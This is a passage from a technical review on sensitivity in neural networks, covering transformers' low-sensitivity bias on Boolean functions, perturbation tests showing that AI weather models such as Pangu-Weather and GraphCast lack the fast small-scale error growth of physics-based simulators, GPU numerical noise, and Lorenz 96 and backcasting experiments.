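The theorems apply to a single pass, in which the network reads the whole string and answers immediately. A model can avoid the difficulty by writing intermediate results in a scratchpad. For the string 1011, it would write the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 regardless of the string's length. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

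The final answer still changes whenever one input bit flips, so the whole procedure has a sensitivity of n, although no step has a sensitivity above 2. A perturbation test on a language model could give a flat result when the model answers immediately and a correct, sensitive one when it reasons first, so a tester should report whether the model reasoned before answering.

When a transformer fails at a sensitive task, sensitivity may not be the cause. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studied a puzzle in which several chains of nodes start from one centre. Given the last node of a chain, the model must find the chain's first node. Frydenlund had earlier conjectured that sensitivity made the puzzle hard, because the right choice depends on a single token.

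Small puzzles became learnable when the training questions named several nodes of the chain, which should lower the sensitivity. But naming just one randomly chosen node worked better, even though the answer still depended on a single token. Frydenlund attributed the improvement to the easier subproblems this created, and judged the evidence on sensitivity inconclusive.

### When the bias helps and when it hides a dependence

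Low sensitivity protects against noise. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance that the output changes is at most p times the average sensitivity. With 100 bits and a 1% flip rate, this bound is 1% for FIRST and about 8% for majority. For parity, the actual chance is 43%.

The bias also helps networks learn despite errors in their training labels. When Bhattamishra and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels for functions that depend on only a few bits, transformers still learned the functions almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the errors and did poorly on new strings.

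Similar evidence comes from more realistic tasks. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that transformers were less sensitive to random changes in single tokens than several other types of network, on images and text. Lower sensitivity was associated with greater robustness, and deliberately reducing sensitivity made transformers even more robust. These results would be expected if the correct answers in such tasks seldom depend on one token.

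The bias also doesn't stop transformers from learning complicated dependencies in ordinary text. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers trained on natural language first learned interactions among a few tokens, then continued to learn interactions among many after progress on the simpler ones levelled off. But a bias that helps on average can still hurt performance on particular tasks, a possibility that *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) raises for neural networks in general.

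In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such a case. They randomly flipped bits in the training strings but kept the original labels, then tested the networks on clean strings. This noise can remove a dependence from the data. Suppose the label is 1 only for the string 111, and each bit has a 25% chance of being flipped. Even when the network sees 111, the probability that the original was 111 is only 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every string, and a network that learns it has a completely flat response, although the true function changes when any bit of 111 is flipped.

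Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 random functions that depended on 5 to 8 bits. Transformers predicted the labels of noisy strings almost as well as possible, but usually failed to learn the true function. High accuracy on data with the same noise therefore did not reveal that a model lacked the true function's sensitivity.

In those tests, a less sensitive function often fit the noisy data better than the true one, so the data alone could explain the failure. To isolate the transformers' own bias, the researchers chose a function for which a much less sensitive alternative was about equally accurate on the noisy strings. The transformers learned the alternative. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the true function, but only if the reward was roughly the right strength.

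The remedy failed in tests where the less sensitive function was far more accurate on the noisy data. Peters and colleagues also caution that many of these effects need high noise rates, which natural data may not have.

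## AI weather models compared with physics-based models

A physics-based simulator is the best available reference for how the atmosphere should respond to a small disturbance, because nobody can work out the correct response by counting, as one can for a string of bits. Testers give the simulator and an AI model the same tiny perturbations, then compare how fast, where and at what scales the two sets of forecasts spread.

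Selz and Craig first made this comparison in a short 2023 pilot study of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. They cut the perturbations to a thousandth of the uncertainty in operational forecasts. Over three days, the spread among Pangu's forecasts grew only about threefold and ended roughly 100,000 times smaller than the spread in the physics-based simulator. If small differences grew this slowly in the real atmosphere, better starting data could extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Developers soon released larger models and models built on other principles, so Selz and Craig repeated the test in 2026 with Pangu and five newer models.

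### Six AI models and four versions of the simulator

| Model | Developer | Design | Time step | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | Transformer | 6 or 24 hours | 260 million |
| Aurora | Microsoft | Transformer, pretrained on varied weather and climate data | 6 hours | 1.3 billion |
| FourCastNet 2 | Nvidia | Transformer-like network that works on wave patterns | 6 hours | not stated |
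| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | Network that passes information between points on a mesh | 6 hours | 37 million |
| NeuralGCM | Google | Fluid equations, with a network for clouds and other small processes | 1 hour | 31 million |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | Diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast | 12 hours | not stated |

All six models were trained on analyses, which are estimates of past weather that combine observations with a forecast model. The most widely used set, ERA5, covers several decades.

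GenCast produces a different forecast for each sample of random noise, so Selz and Craig gave every ensemble member the same noise. The members then differed only in their starting conditions. Aurora, GraphCast and GenCast need two successive states of the atmosphere as input, and Selz and Craig perturbed only the later one. The unperturbed earlier state might have weakened these models' response, but it can't explain the weak response of Pangu, which takes a single state.

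The researchers ran the ICON simulator with grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 kilometres. The 2.5-kilometre version computes the rising air in large storm clouds directly, while the coarser versions estimate its effects with a simplified formula. The finest version served as the main reference, but its five forecasts took about 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 16 for a Pangu ensemble.

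The coarse versions of ICON served as a control for blurring. Most of the AI models had a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, or about 28 kilometres, but their forecasts were smoother than that spacing would imply, with too little wind energy at wavelengths below 500 to 1,000 kilometres. ICON at 80 kilometres was about as smooth as most of them. Tiny errors still grew fast in this version, which suggests that blurring alone does not explain why the AI models lacked this fast growth.

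### Reading the spread

Selz and Craig measured the ensemble spread as difference kinetic energy, or DKE:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Here u is the west–east wind, v is the south–north wind, and the variance is taken across the five ensemble members at each point. To get a single number, the researchers averaged DKE over the globe.

DKE depends on the square of the wind differences, so perturbations cut to 0.1% of their normal size start with a millionth of the usual DKE. In the 2.5-kilometre ICON run, DKE rose by about five orders of magnitude in the first 12 hours, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold. If they had doubled once a day, as errors in operational forecasts roughly do, they would have grown by about 40% in that time. After half a day, a perturbation that started at one thousandth of today's uncertainty had therefore grown to about a third of it.

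The growth then slowed. After about 48 hours, ICON and all the AI models had similar growth rates, although their spread differed greatly. A tester who measured only the growth rate from the third day onwards would have found little wrong with any of the AI models.

### Six characteristics of the butterfly effect

A rise in spread can have many causes. To check the cause, Selz and Craig took six predictions from the three-stage account of error growth, in which errors start in storm clouds, spread outwards and finally alter large weather systems. They measured each one separately:

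- **Early growth rate.** Tiny perturbations should grow much faster than large ones, so the researchers calculated the growth rate of DKE over the first 12 hours.
- **Link to precipitation.** Early growth should occur where water vapour condenses and releases heat. The researchers took the quarter of the globe with the most spread after 12 hours and the quarter with the least, and divided the average precipitation in one by that in the other.
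- **Difference from the operational pattern.** Large errors grow mainly in large weather systems, so tiny ones should produce a different map. The test was the correlation between each run's map of spread and that of the European weather centre's operational ensemble.
- **Small scales first.** The starting perturbations had most of their energy at wavelengths of around 500 kilometres. After 12 hours, the peak should have moved to the smallest scales the model can represent.
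- **Divergent wind.** Air flows outwards from the tops of storm clouds, and this divergent motion should account for most of the early growth. In large weather systems the wind mostly circles around highs and lows, which is called rotational motion.
- **A limit to prediction.** Below some perturbation size, further cuts should add less and less to the prediction time.

All four versions of ICON had all six characteristics, at least qualitatively. None of the AI models did. Their runs fell into two sets, one with slow early growth and one with numerical noise:

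| Characteristic | ICON | AI runs with slow growth | AI runs with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth | Very fast | Normal daily rate, or a slight decline | Raised, by widely varying amounts |
| Link to precipitation | Close | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |
| Correlation with operational pattern | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Highly variable |
| Peak of the spread after 12 hours | Moved to small scales | Moved to larger scales | Some movement to small scales |
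| Share of growth from divergent wind | Above 50% | 30% to 40% | Below 50%, variable |
| Limit to prediction | 12 to 13 days | None | Some sign of one, at 15 to 17 days where clear |

The slow-growth runs were those of Pangu and Aurora, and the CPU runs of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. In these runs, a tiny perturbation behaved much like a scaled-down large one. The pilot study had already found this in Pangu. After three days, Pangu's maps of spread from full-sized and thousandth-sized perturbations had a correlation of 0.74. For ICON at 20 kilometres, the correlation was 0.21, because different processes drive the growth of large and tiny errors.

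Model size and design seemed to make little difference to how slowly the perturbations grew. Aurora has five times as many weights as Pangu, and NeuralGCM solves fluid equations for the large-scale flow, but perturbations grew slowly in both, much as they did in Pangu. Selz and Craig suspect that the cause is the training data, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the test perturbations.

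### Fast growth that came from numerical noise

GraphCast, GenCast, and the GPU versions of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM did show faster early growth. GraphCast's growth rate was closest to ICON's, so a tester who looked only at that rate might have concluded that GraphCast had learned the butterfly effect.

The maps did not support this. In ICON, the early spread was concentrated in areas of heavy precipitation, such as East Asia and the western Pacific, while in the noisy AI runs much of it was scattered evenly, with no close link to precipitation.

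Switching to a CPU gave more direct evidence of noise. The fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five. The researchers could not run GenCast on a CPU, so the evidence of noise in that model comes from the pattern of its spread and the way the spread stopped growing.

At a single small scale, the average wind is close to zero, so once the ensemble members have become unrelated, var(u) + var(v) equals the average of u² + v². Kinetic energy is half of u² + v², so DKE should level off at twice the kinetic energy at that scale. In the noisy runs, the small-scale spread stopped growing between 12 and 72 hours at less than a tenth of this level, whereas a physical error would have kept growing.

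Selz and Craig think the noise is probably specific to GPUs. AI models often run on GPUs at reduced numerical precision, and the resulting rounding errors can be larger than a perturbation of 0.1%. GPUs can also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, partly because they may add the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A simple control is to run an ensemble with no perturbation, since any spread must then come from noise or deliberate randomness in the model.

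Numerical noise can also be too small to notice in ordinary use. Total kinetic energy was almost identical at every scale in the GPU and CPU runs. The noise became obvious only when the researchers subtracted one ensemble member from another, as any perturbation test does.

### How noise can imitate a limit to prediction

For the sixth characteristic, the researchers used their runs at ten perturbation sizes. They plotted the prediction time, which is how long DKE took to reach a quarter of its saturation level in ICON, against the logarithm of the perturbation size. They then fitted one straight line to the four largest sizes (100% to 10%) and another to the four smallest (1% to 0.1%). If the slopes are m0 for the large sizes and m1 for the small ones, the limit index is

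limit index = 1 − m1/m0

If a tenfold cut in the perturbation adds the same number of days at both ends of the size range, the slopes are equal and the index is 0, which indicates no limit. If cuts at the small end add no days, m1 is 0 and the index is 1.

In ICON, the prediction time rose steadily as the perturbation shrank from 100% to about 10%, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A higher error threshold would give a longer prediction time. In the slow-growth AI runs, the prediction time kept rising at the same rate down to 0.1%, and the index was close to 0.

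The index was close to 1 in the noisy runs, which by this measure looked roughly right. A simple model shows how noise can have this effect. Suppose errors double every day whatever their size, so that there is no butterfly effect, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 64 times today's starting uncertainty. Suppose also that rounding adds a random error equal to 2% of today's uncertainty at the start of each run. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so for a perturbation of size d the prediction time in days is

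T = log₂(64 / √(d² + 0.02²))

| Perturbation size d | Prediction time without noise | Prediction time with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.00 days | 6.00 days |
| 10% | 9.32 days | 9.29 days |
| 1% | 12.64 days | 11.48 days |
| 0.1% | 15.97 days | 11.64 days |

Without noise, each tenfold cut in the initial error adds 3.3 days and the limit index is 0. With noise, the last cut adds only 0.16 days, and the index calculated from these four error sizes is about 0.95. The noise also makes the error grow quickly at first, because it immediately raises a 0.1% error to 2%. Yet the underlying system has no limit, since a computer with half the rounding error would give one more day.

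GraphCast behaved roughly as this model predicts. Its apparent limit was about 15 days on a GPU and 17 on a CPU. DKE was five times lower on the CPU, so wind differences were about 2.2 times smaller, which should add slightly more than a day if errors double daily. The observed shift was about two days, which matches the predicted direction and roughly matches the predicted size. For FourCastNet and GenCast, the curve bent only at perturbations of 0.2% to 0.5%, and it is unclear whether the bend is significant. In ICON, the bend began at about 10%.

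A curve that levels off is weak evidence of a physical limit unless the tester also measures the noise. Noise is less likely to reproduce the expected map, scale and type of wind, and no AI run matched ICON on all three.

### A version of Pangu with faster growth

Huawei released four Pangu networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Selz and Craig's 2026 study covered only the two with the longest steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each of the four continuously and found that tiny perturbations grew faster in networks with shorter time steps. In the 1-hour network, the smallest errors grew fastest, and errors saturated first at small scales and then spread to larger ones, much as in ICON.

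Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this growth "butterfly-like" but do not claim it is the real butterfly effect. The fastest early growth did not necessarily occur where there was precipitation. At the smallest scales, the spread eventually rose above twice the energy in ERA5, the level at which physical errors should saturate. The 1-hour network had some of the six characteristics without the link to precipitation. All four networks share Pangu's design, so the 1-hour result also shows that slow growth is not a fixed property of that design.

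### Ensembles that generate their own spread

Several newer AI models are probabilistic, meaning they draw random numbers to produce a range of forecasts from one starting state. Developers train them to give a realistic spread, so one might expect them to handle error growth better.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four of these models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the European centre's AIFS-ENS and the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM. They ran or obtained 50 forecasts from each, starting on 26 June 2021, the date Selz and Craig used. The reference was the centre's physics-based operational ensemble, which also has 50 members. They measured DKE over five days at a height of about 5.5 kilometres, separately for wavelengths of 40,000, 4,000 and 400 kilometres.

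At the two longer wavelengths, the AI ensembles looked realistic. The spread in FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM started smaller than in the physics-based ensemble, caught up after about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. GenCast's spread was similar to the physics-based ensemble's from its first forecast step.

At a wavelength of 400 kilometres, the spread in the physics-based ensemble stayed constant, which was correct because the uncertainty in today's starting data is already large enough to saturate that scale. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS also started near saturation and stayed there. NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread. Its spread should then have grown quickly, but it fell during the first few hours and levelled off too low. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the wavelength is close to the smallest that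 NeuralGCM's coarse grid can represent, or because part of its training ignored wavelengths shorter than about 500 kilometres.

The researchers conclude from these results that AI models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors, but the evidence comes almost entirely from NeuralGCM. The test could not show whether the other three models can produce such growth, because their errors had no room to grow at 400 kilometres.

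Chen and colleagues also tracked how the kinetic energy at each scale changed during the forecast. In the physics-based ensemble, small scales lost energy over four and a half days. NeuralGCM partly reproduced this loss. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, small scales gained energy, possibly because both models use random noise that is uncorrelated between neighbouring points.

*A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast's forecasts for the whole of 2021 with the European centre's single high-resolution forecast and its ensemble, and reached a similar finding. GenCast's spread grew too weakly at planetary scales. From the first forecast step, its kinetic energy levelled off at small scales instead of continuing to fall with wavelength.

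Kim and colleagues split the wind into rotational and divergent parts to find out what the tail was. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about the study, the two parts should differ clearly in strength at certain scales, but in GenCast they converged to the same strength. The two parts are also equally strong in pure random noise. The team found the same flat tail in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS, and suspected that it was left over from the noise the models use to generate forecasts.

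*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, the paper that introduced GenCast, gave a more favourable account, reporting that the energy spectra of the model's forecasts closely match ERA5 after both 1 and 15 days. The two findings are largely compatible. When energy falls with the third power of the wavenumber, a wave one tenth as long has a thousandth of the energy, so a spectrum can match closely over most of its range and still have noise at the smallest scales. A realistic amount of small-scale variation is therefore not evidence of realistic error growth.

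### What large perturbations can and cannot show

The studies by Chen and Kim and their colleagues did not repeat Selz and Craig's test. The members of a probabilistic ensemble differ because the model adds new randomness, often at every step. Their spread therefore combines the growth of old differences with new ones, and a tester can't separate the two from the total alone. The starting conditions may contribute little to the spread. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper on another generative weather model, reports that perturbing them improved GenCast's skill by less than 1% in its developers' tests.

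The differences are also too large, because errors of today's operational size hide any that spread from storm clouds to larger scales. An ensemble with a realistic overall spread shows that the model represents today's forecast uncertainty well, but not what would happen if that uncertainty were a thousand times smaller.

Tests with large, deliberate perturbations show the same contrast. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used the gradients of the AI model FuXi to search for the most damaging error in the starting conditions of 12 tropical cyclones. They limited the error to about the size of the uncertainty in real starting data, then put the same errors into WRF, a physics-based model.

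The errors grew rapidly and in similar patterns in FuXi, an AI model, and WRF, a physics-based model. After five days, they had moved the predicted position of Typhoon Chanthu by more than 1,400 kilometres in both. Random perturbations of the same size grew much less, so the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) also notes that Pangu, another AI model, damps noise, and links this to the model's long time steps.

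Pu and colleagues also varied the limit on perturbation size for Chanthu. Their smallest limit allowed an eighth of the standard energy, or about 35% of the standard wind differences. That is still well above the roughly 10% at which, according to Selz and Craig, small-scale errors begin to dominate. FuXi's strong response is good evidence that an AI model can be sensitive to realistic errors, but such a model could still fail to respond to tiny ones.

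Leung (2026) objects in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* that the butterfly effect does exist in current AI models. In Leung's experiments, Pangu's forecasts of Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag path in 2023, were sensitive to the starting conditions in some circumstances. This would be strong evidence against a claim that Pangu is not chaotic, but Selz and Craig make a different claim, that smaller perturbations do not grow faster in Pangu. One sensitive typhoon track does not settle that.

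Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing growth harms current forecasts, whose initial errors are already large, although they allow that it could matter in rare situations such as heavy storms over North America. They also consider the GPU noise irrelevant when initial errors are that large. However, small-scale noise can cause trouble when forecasts feed back into the starting data. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024), researchers repeatedly corrected AI forecasts with pressure observations and started new forecasts from the results. All the purely machine-learned models became unstable within four weeks, and small-scale noise built up in several of them.

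### How far one date and one simulator can be trusted

Selz and Craig started every run on a single date, which they chose for its strong storms. The runs covered the whole globe, so they included winter weather in the southern hemisphere and conditions over the oceans. Still, if the butterfly effect is intermittent, the figure of 12 to 13 days could differ for another date. Chen and colleagues used the same date, so their study does not test this possibility.

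In a partial check, Hassanzadeh and colleagues took one starting state a month from 2020 and 2021 and ran 16 forecasts from each, perturbed with smooth artificial noise. Pangu's 24-hour network again showed slow growth at a rate that did not depend on perturbation size. This behaviour is therefore unlikely to be specific to one day in June or to the European centre's perturbations. No comparable check exists for most of the other models.

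Five ensemble members is also a small sample. At a single point, a variance estimated from five values has a typical error of about 70%. Averaging over the globe greatly reduces this error, and even 70% would be negligible compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude. The error matters more for small differences, such as the slight bends in the GenCast and FourCastNet curves.

The 2.5-kilometre version of the ICON simulator needed too much computing time for the runs at ten perturbation sizes, so the limit of 12 to 13 days comes from the coarser versions, which estimate the effects of storm clouds by formula. The four versions gave similar results, but they share much of their code and physics. Some independent support comes from PlaSim, a simpler climate model, in which Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or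 two.

All of this evidence comes from simulators. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that an AI model is not wrong just because it disagrees with a numerical model, since numerical models also have known faults.

Even if ICON is wrong, the fast error growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM was an artefact, because it disappeared when the models ran on a CPU, and a real atmospheric effect would not depend on the processor. The slow growth in Pangu and Aurora, however, is a fault only if physics-based models are right about how tiny errors behave.

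## Experiments in which the true sensitivity is known

When a set of equations defines a system, a tester can calculate how fast tiny errors should grow without having to trust an atmospheric simulator. In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks of the same design on different selections of data from such a system, then compared each network's response with that of the equations.

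### A toy atmosphere with slow and fast variables

The system is Lorenz 96, which Edward Lorenz proposed in 1996. Its two-scale version has 8 slow variables, X₁ to X₈, which stand for large weather patterns and form a ring, like points around a circle of latitude. Each slow variable has 32 fast variables attached to it, making 256 in all, which stand for small-scale processes. With the constants that Hassanzadeh and colleagues chose, the equations are

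dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (Yᵢ,₁ + Yᵢ,₂ + … + Yᵢ,₃₂)

dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ

The product at the start of each equation passes activity between neighbours. The terms −Xᵢ and −10Yᵢ,ⱼ damp the variables, ten times more strongly for the fast ones. The constant 20 supplies energy, as sunlight does for the atmosphere. Each slow variable drives its own 32 fast variables, and their sum feeds back on it.

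An error in the fast variables grows quickly, changes that sum and so disturbs the slow variables. Errors are thought to spread from storm clouds to large weather systems in a similar way. One unit of time in the equations corresponds to about five days of weather, based on how fast large errors double.

### Twelve networks and two kinds of growth

The researchers trained six networks to predict the system's future and six to predict its past. In each set of six, three networks used only the slow variables and three used all 264 variables. Their time steps were equivalent to 36 minutes, 3 hours and 6 hours. The researchers also used the 36-minute step to solve the equations.

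All twelve networks had seven hidden layers of 1,024 units and used mean squared error as the loss. Each learned from 9 million examples taken from one long solution of the equations. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each network so that a poor setting would not handicap any of them.

The network with only slow variables and 6-hour steps most resembles a real AI weather model, whose training data also leave out small and fast processes. The network with all the variables and 36-minute steps had complete data. The researchers took 100 starting states, ran 100 slightly perturbed forecasts from each, and measured the spread in the slow variables. They repeated this with smaller perturbations.

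The spread grew exponentially in the network with only slow variables and 6-hour steps, at a rate independent of perturbation size. Small perturbations grew rapidly in the network with complete data, and the growth depended on their size, as in the equations. Shortening the time step without adding the fast variables made little difference.

The match was imperfect because the spread in the network with complete data grew too fast at the very start of the runs. In the networks without fast variables, the spread initially grew at closer to the correct rate, but its growth never sped up afterwards. A tester who looked only at the first moments would therefore have preferred the networks that lacked the butterfly effect.

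Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network on all three variables of Lorenz's 1963 equations, which have no separate fast scale. They compared the network's ensemble spread with that of the equations, averaging over 10,000 starting states. The two agreed closely at every perturbation size, and neither showed the butterfly effect. In this system, the growth rate should stay the same as the perturbation shrinks, and the network reproduced that behavior.

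### Measuring the Lyapunov exponents

The researchers put numbers on the difference by measuring how fast tiny errors grow in the slow variables. They started two runs 0.0001 apart. After every step they recorded how much the gap had grown, then moved the second run back to a distance of 0.0001 in the direction to which the gap now pointed. This keeps the error tiny however long the test lasts. If the slow part of the gap is gₘ after step m, and was sₘ just before that step, the exponent is

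λ = (1/T) × [ln(g₁/s₁) + ln(g₂/s₂) + …]

where T is the total time covered by the steps. They discarded an initial period of half a day, measured for the next day or so and averaged the results over 20 starting states. The method needs only the ability to run the model, so they could apply it to the equations and the networks in the same way.

| System | Exponent for the slow variables, per time unit | Time for a tiny error to double |
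|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 ± 6.3 | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute steps | 26.8 ± 6.5 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 36-minute steps | 3.05 ± 1.84 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 6-hour steps | 2.81 ± 1.59 | 30 hours |

The doubling times are calculated from the exponents, taking one time unit as five days. The network with complete data gives a value consistent with the true one, while the networks without fast variables give values that are too low by a factor of seven or eight. The measurements are rough because a day contains only four 6-hour steps, but this gap is far larger than the uncertainty.

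In the true equations, tiny errors grew at about the same rate in the fast variables (24.3 per time unit) as in the slow ones. The fast variables determine this growth rate for the whole system, so a network trained without them has no access to the process that makes tiny errors grow. The factor of eight applies only to tiny errors. In the true system, growth slows once the errors in the fast variables have saturated, whereas in the slow-variable network, small and large errors grow at about the same rate.

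### Why the more realistic network forecast worse

The network with complete data had the right sensitivity, but its error in the slow variables after 4.5 days was about seven times that of the network with only slow variables and 6-hour steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the rapid error growth that the fast variables bring with them. The errors after a single step suggest that something else contributed:

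| Time step | Error in slow variables, slow-only network | Error in slow variables, all-variable network |
|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 0.0056 | 0.038 |
| 3 hours | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| 6 hours | 0.048 | 0.29 |

After one step, the networks with all the variables already had errors six to seven times larger than those of the slow-only networks. They could have matched the slow-only networks by ignoring the fast variables, so their larger errors must come from imperfect training. One likely reason is that the loss averages over every variable, so the 8 slow variables make up only 3% of the loss when there are 264 variables in total. A network of the same size also has to learn a much harder function.

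The forecasts started from exact states, so a perfect copy of the equations would have made almost no error at 4.5 days. The network with complete data began with a larger error of its own, which its realistic sensitivity then magnified. A realistic response may well reduce accuracy when a network or its starting data are imperfect, but the result does not show that it always does.

### Predicting the past

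The researchers trained the other six networks on reversed examples, so that each network received a state and learned to output the one before it. They call this backcasting, and it should be nearly impossible for a system with friction.

The flow of heat along a rod shows why. Fine ripples in temperature fade quickly, and ripples one tenth as long fade a hundred times as fast. When a computer runs the heat equation backwards, each ripple grows as fast as it used to fade. Even a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place soon swamps the answer, beginning with the error's finest ripples.

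Chaotic systems with friction have the same problem. The Lyapunov exponents of the 1963 Lorenz equations are about 0.91, 0 and −14.57. Reversing time changes their signs, so errors grow at a rate of 14.57, which is 16 times the rate in a forecast. The reversed solution also leaves the attractor, the set of states to which the system normally returns. In Lorenz 96, friction is strongest on the fast variables, and they blow up first. When the researchers solved these equations backwards, the values reached ten billion in a fraction of a time unit.

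The backcasting network with only slow variables and 6-hour steps did not blow up. Its predictions of the past were skilful, though less accurate than the matching forecasts. The network with complete data blew up much as the equations do. After a single step, most backcasting networks were about as accurate as their forecasting counterparts, so the failure came mainly from errors that grew over repeated steps.

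Backcasting is therefore a second test for the missing fast processes, and it requires no choice of perturbation size. If a network can run a system with strong friction backwards for days, its training data probably lacked the processes that make the past hard to recover.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then applied the test to the atmosphere. They built a transformer based on Pangu's design and trained it on 40 years of ERA5 data, with one-degree grid spacing and 24-hour steps. They measured skill by the correlation between the predicted and real patterns of departures from normal at a height of about 5.5 kilometres. By convention, a forecast is skilful while this correlation is above 0.6.

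The forecasts remained skilful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5 days. Tiny perturbations grew slowly and at nearly the same rate in both directions, although they should grow explosively in a reversed atmosphere.

ERA5 is not a closed system, because its makers continually correct it with observations. The researchers therefore repeated the test on output from the climate model PlaSim, which runs without such corrections. Backcasting worked again with three different network designs, though the forecasts stayed skilful for 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as the backcasts, compared with 1.4 times for ERA5.

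Shortening the time step from 24 to 6 hours raised the ratio to 1.6 for ERA5 and 1.8 for the PlaSim transformer. The ERA5 ratio was also highest in the tropics, where heat release in clouds makes the air's behaviour hardest to reverse. Both patterns fit the idea that the ratio reflects how much irreversible physics the data still contain.

Skilful backcasting can seem to violate the second law of thermodynamics, which gives time a direction. The researchers explain it with a simpler case. Suppose a quantity shrinks according to dx/dt = −x. If it equals 1 now, it must have been 2.72 one time unit ago, and any error in the present value grows by the same factor when traced back. Suppose instead that random disturbances keep the quantity fluctuating around zero. Large values are then rare, and the best estimate of its value one unit ago is 0.37, the same as the best forecast for one unit ahead.

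Removing the fast variables has a similar effect, because their influence on the slow ones then looks partly random. The network estimates which past state usually precedes the present one rather than running the physics in reverse. A perfect statistical method given the same incomplete data could also backcast, so success is evidence that the data are incomplete, not necessarily that the network learned them badly.

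### Four versions of Pangu-Weather

The researchers tested the idea on a leading weather model, without training anything themselves, by using Huawei's four official Pangu networks. Huawei trained all four on ERA5 at its full quarter-degree resolution, but with different time steps.

Huawei meant the networks with shorter steps only to fill gaps, so a 31-hour forecast would use the 24-hour, 6-hour and 1-hour networks once each. When Selz and Craig ran Pangu this way in their 2023 pilot study, the ensemble spread dropped whenever the forecast switched networks, most of all when the 24-hour network took over. This is consistent with how tiny perturbations grow, which is slowly in the 24-hour network and faster in the networks with shorter steps.

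The 24-hour network, however, stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. As in Lorenz 96, Hassanzadeh and colleagues see a trade-off in which less coarse-graining in time brings faster error growth but worse forecasts.

This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in Lorenz 96, however, because the time step also sets how often the network runs. A two-day forecast takes two steps with the 24-hour network but 48 with the 1-hour network, which gives small errors many more chances to build up. The fall in skill is therefore weak evidence about coarse-graining. According to Selz and Craig, this loss of accuracy at short steps is why Huawei used the short-step networks only to fill gaps.

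In the Lorenz 96 networks without fast variables, cutting the time step from 6 hours to 36 minutes barely changed the exponent. If ERA5 lacked small scales altogether, a shorter step should not have made errors grow much faster in Pangu either. ERA5 comes from a weather model with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, so it keeps some small-scale motion, and the 1-hour network may have learned real error growth from it. The faster growth could also come partly from faults in the network.

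Besides the 1-hour network's excess small-scale variation and its growth away from precipitation, Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn of instability near the poles, which can appear when the networks with short steps run freely and accounts for part of the rapid growth there. The researchers therefore left out latitudes above 60 degrees when they measured the spread, but their breakdown of the spread by wavelength covers the whole globe. Maps of the 1-hour network's early spread show coherent patterns rather than uniform noise, which makes a pure rounding artefact less likely. The researchers say that separating the instabilities from what the network learned will take further work.

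### Controls for numerical noise

Hassanzadeh and colleagues used three controls against the kind of processor noise that Selz and Craig found.

When the Pangu ensembles were rerun with the perturbation set to zero, all the members stayed identical, so the spread was exactly zero throughout. This rules out a processor that gives different results when it repeats the same calculation.

A model can pass the zero-perturbation test and still have rounding noise that affects every other run. Identical inputs go through identical rounding, so the errors cancel when the tester subtracts one run from another. Slightly different inputs can lead to different rounding at many points in the network, which adds differences that the tester did not introduce.

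A tester can check for this by changing the numerical precision. The researchers used 32-bit numbers throughout and switched off TF32, a faster mode in which a graphics processor keeps only about three significant digits for some calculations. With TF32 on, the spread in Pangu grew noticeably more. Growth that depends on precision is at least partly artificial, so a tester should repeat the smallest perturbations at a second precision, preferably a higher one.

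They also ran all their experiments on the same computer cluster with the same type of graphics processor. Using the same hardware makes the four Pangu networks comparable, but it cannot reveal an artefact that affects all four.

Replacing smooth noise with independent random noise at each point made little difference to how the perturbations grew. Including the polar regions made tiny perturbations grow faster in the networks with short steps, so instabilities there could have been mistaken for a butterfly effect.

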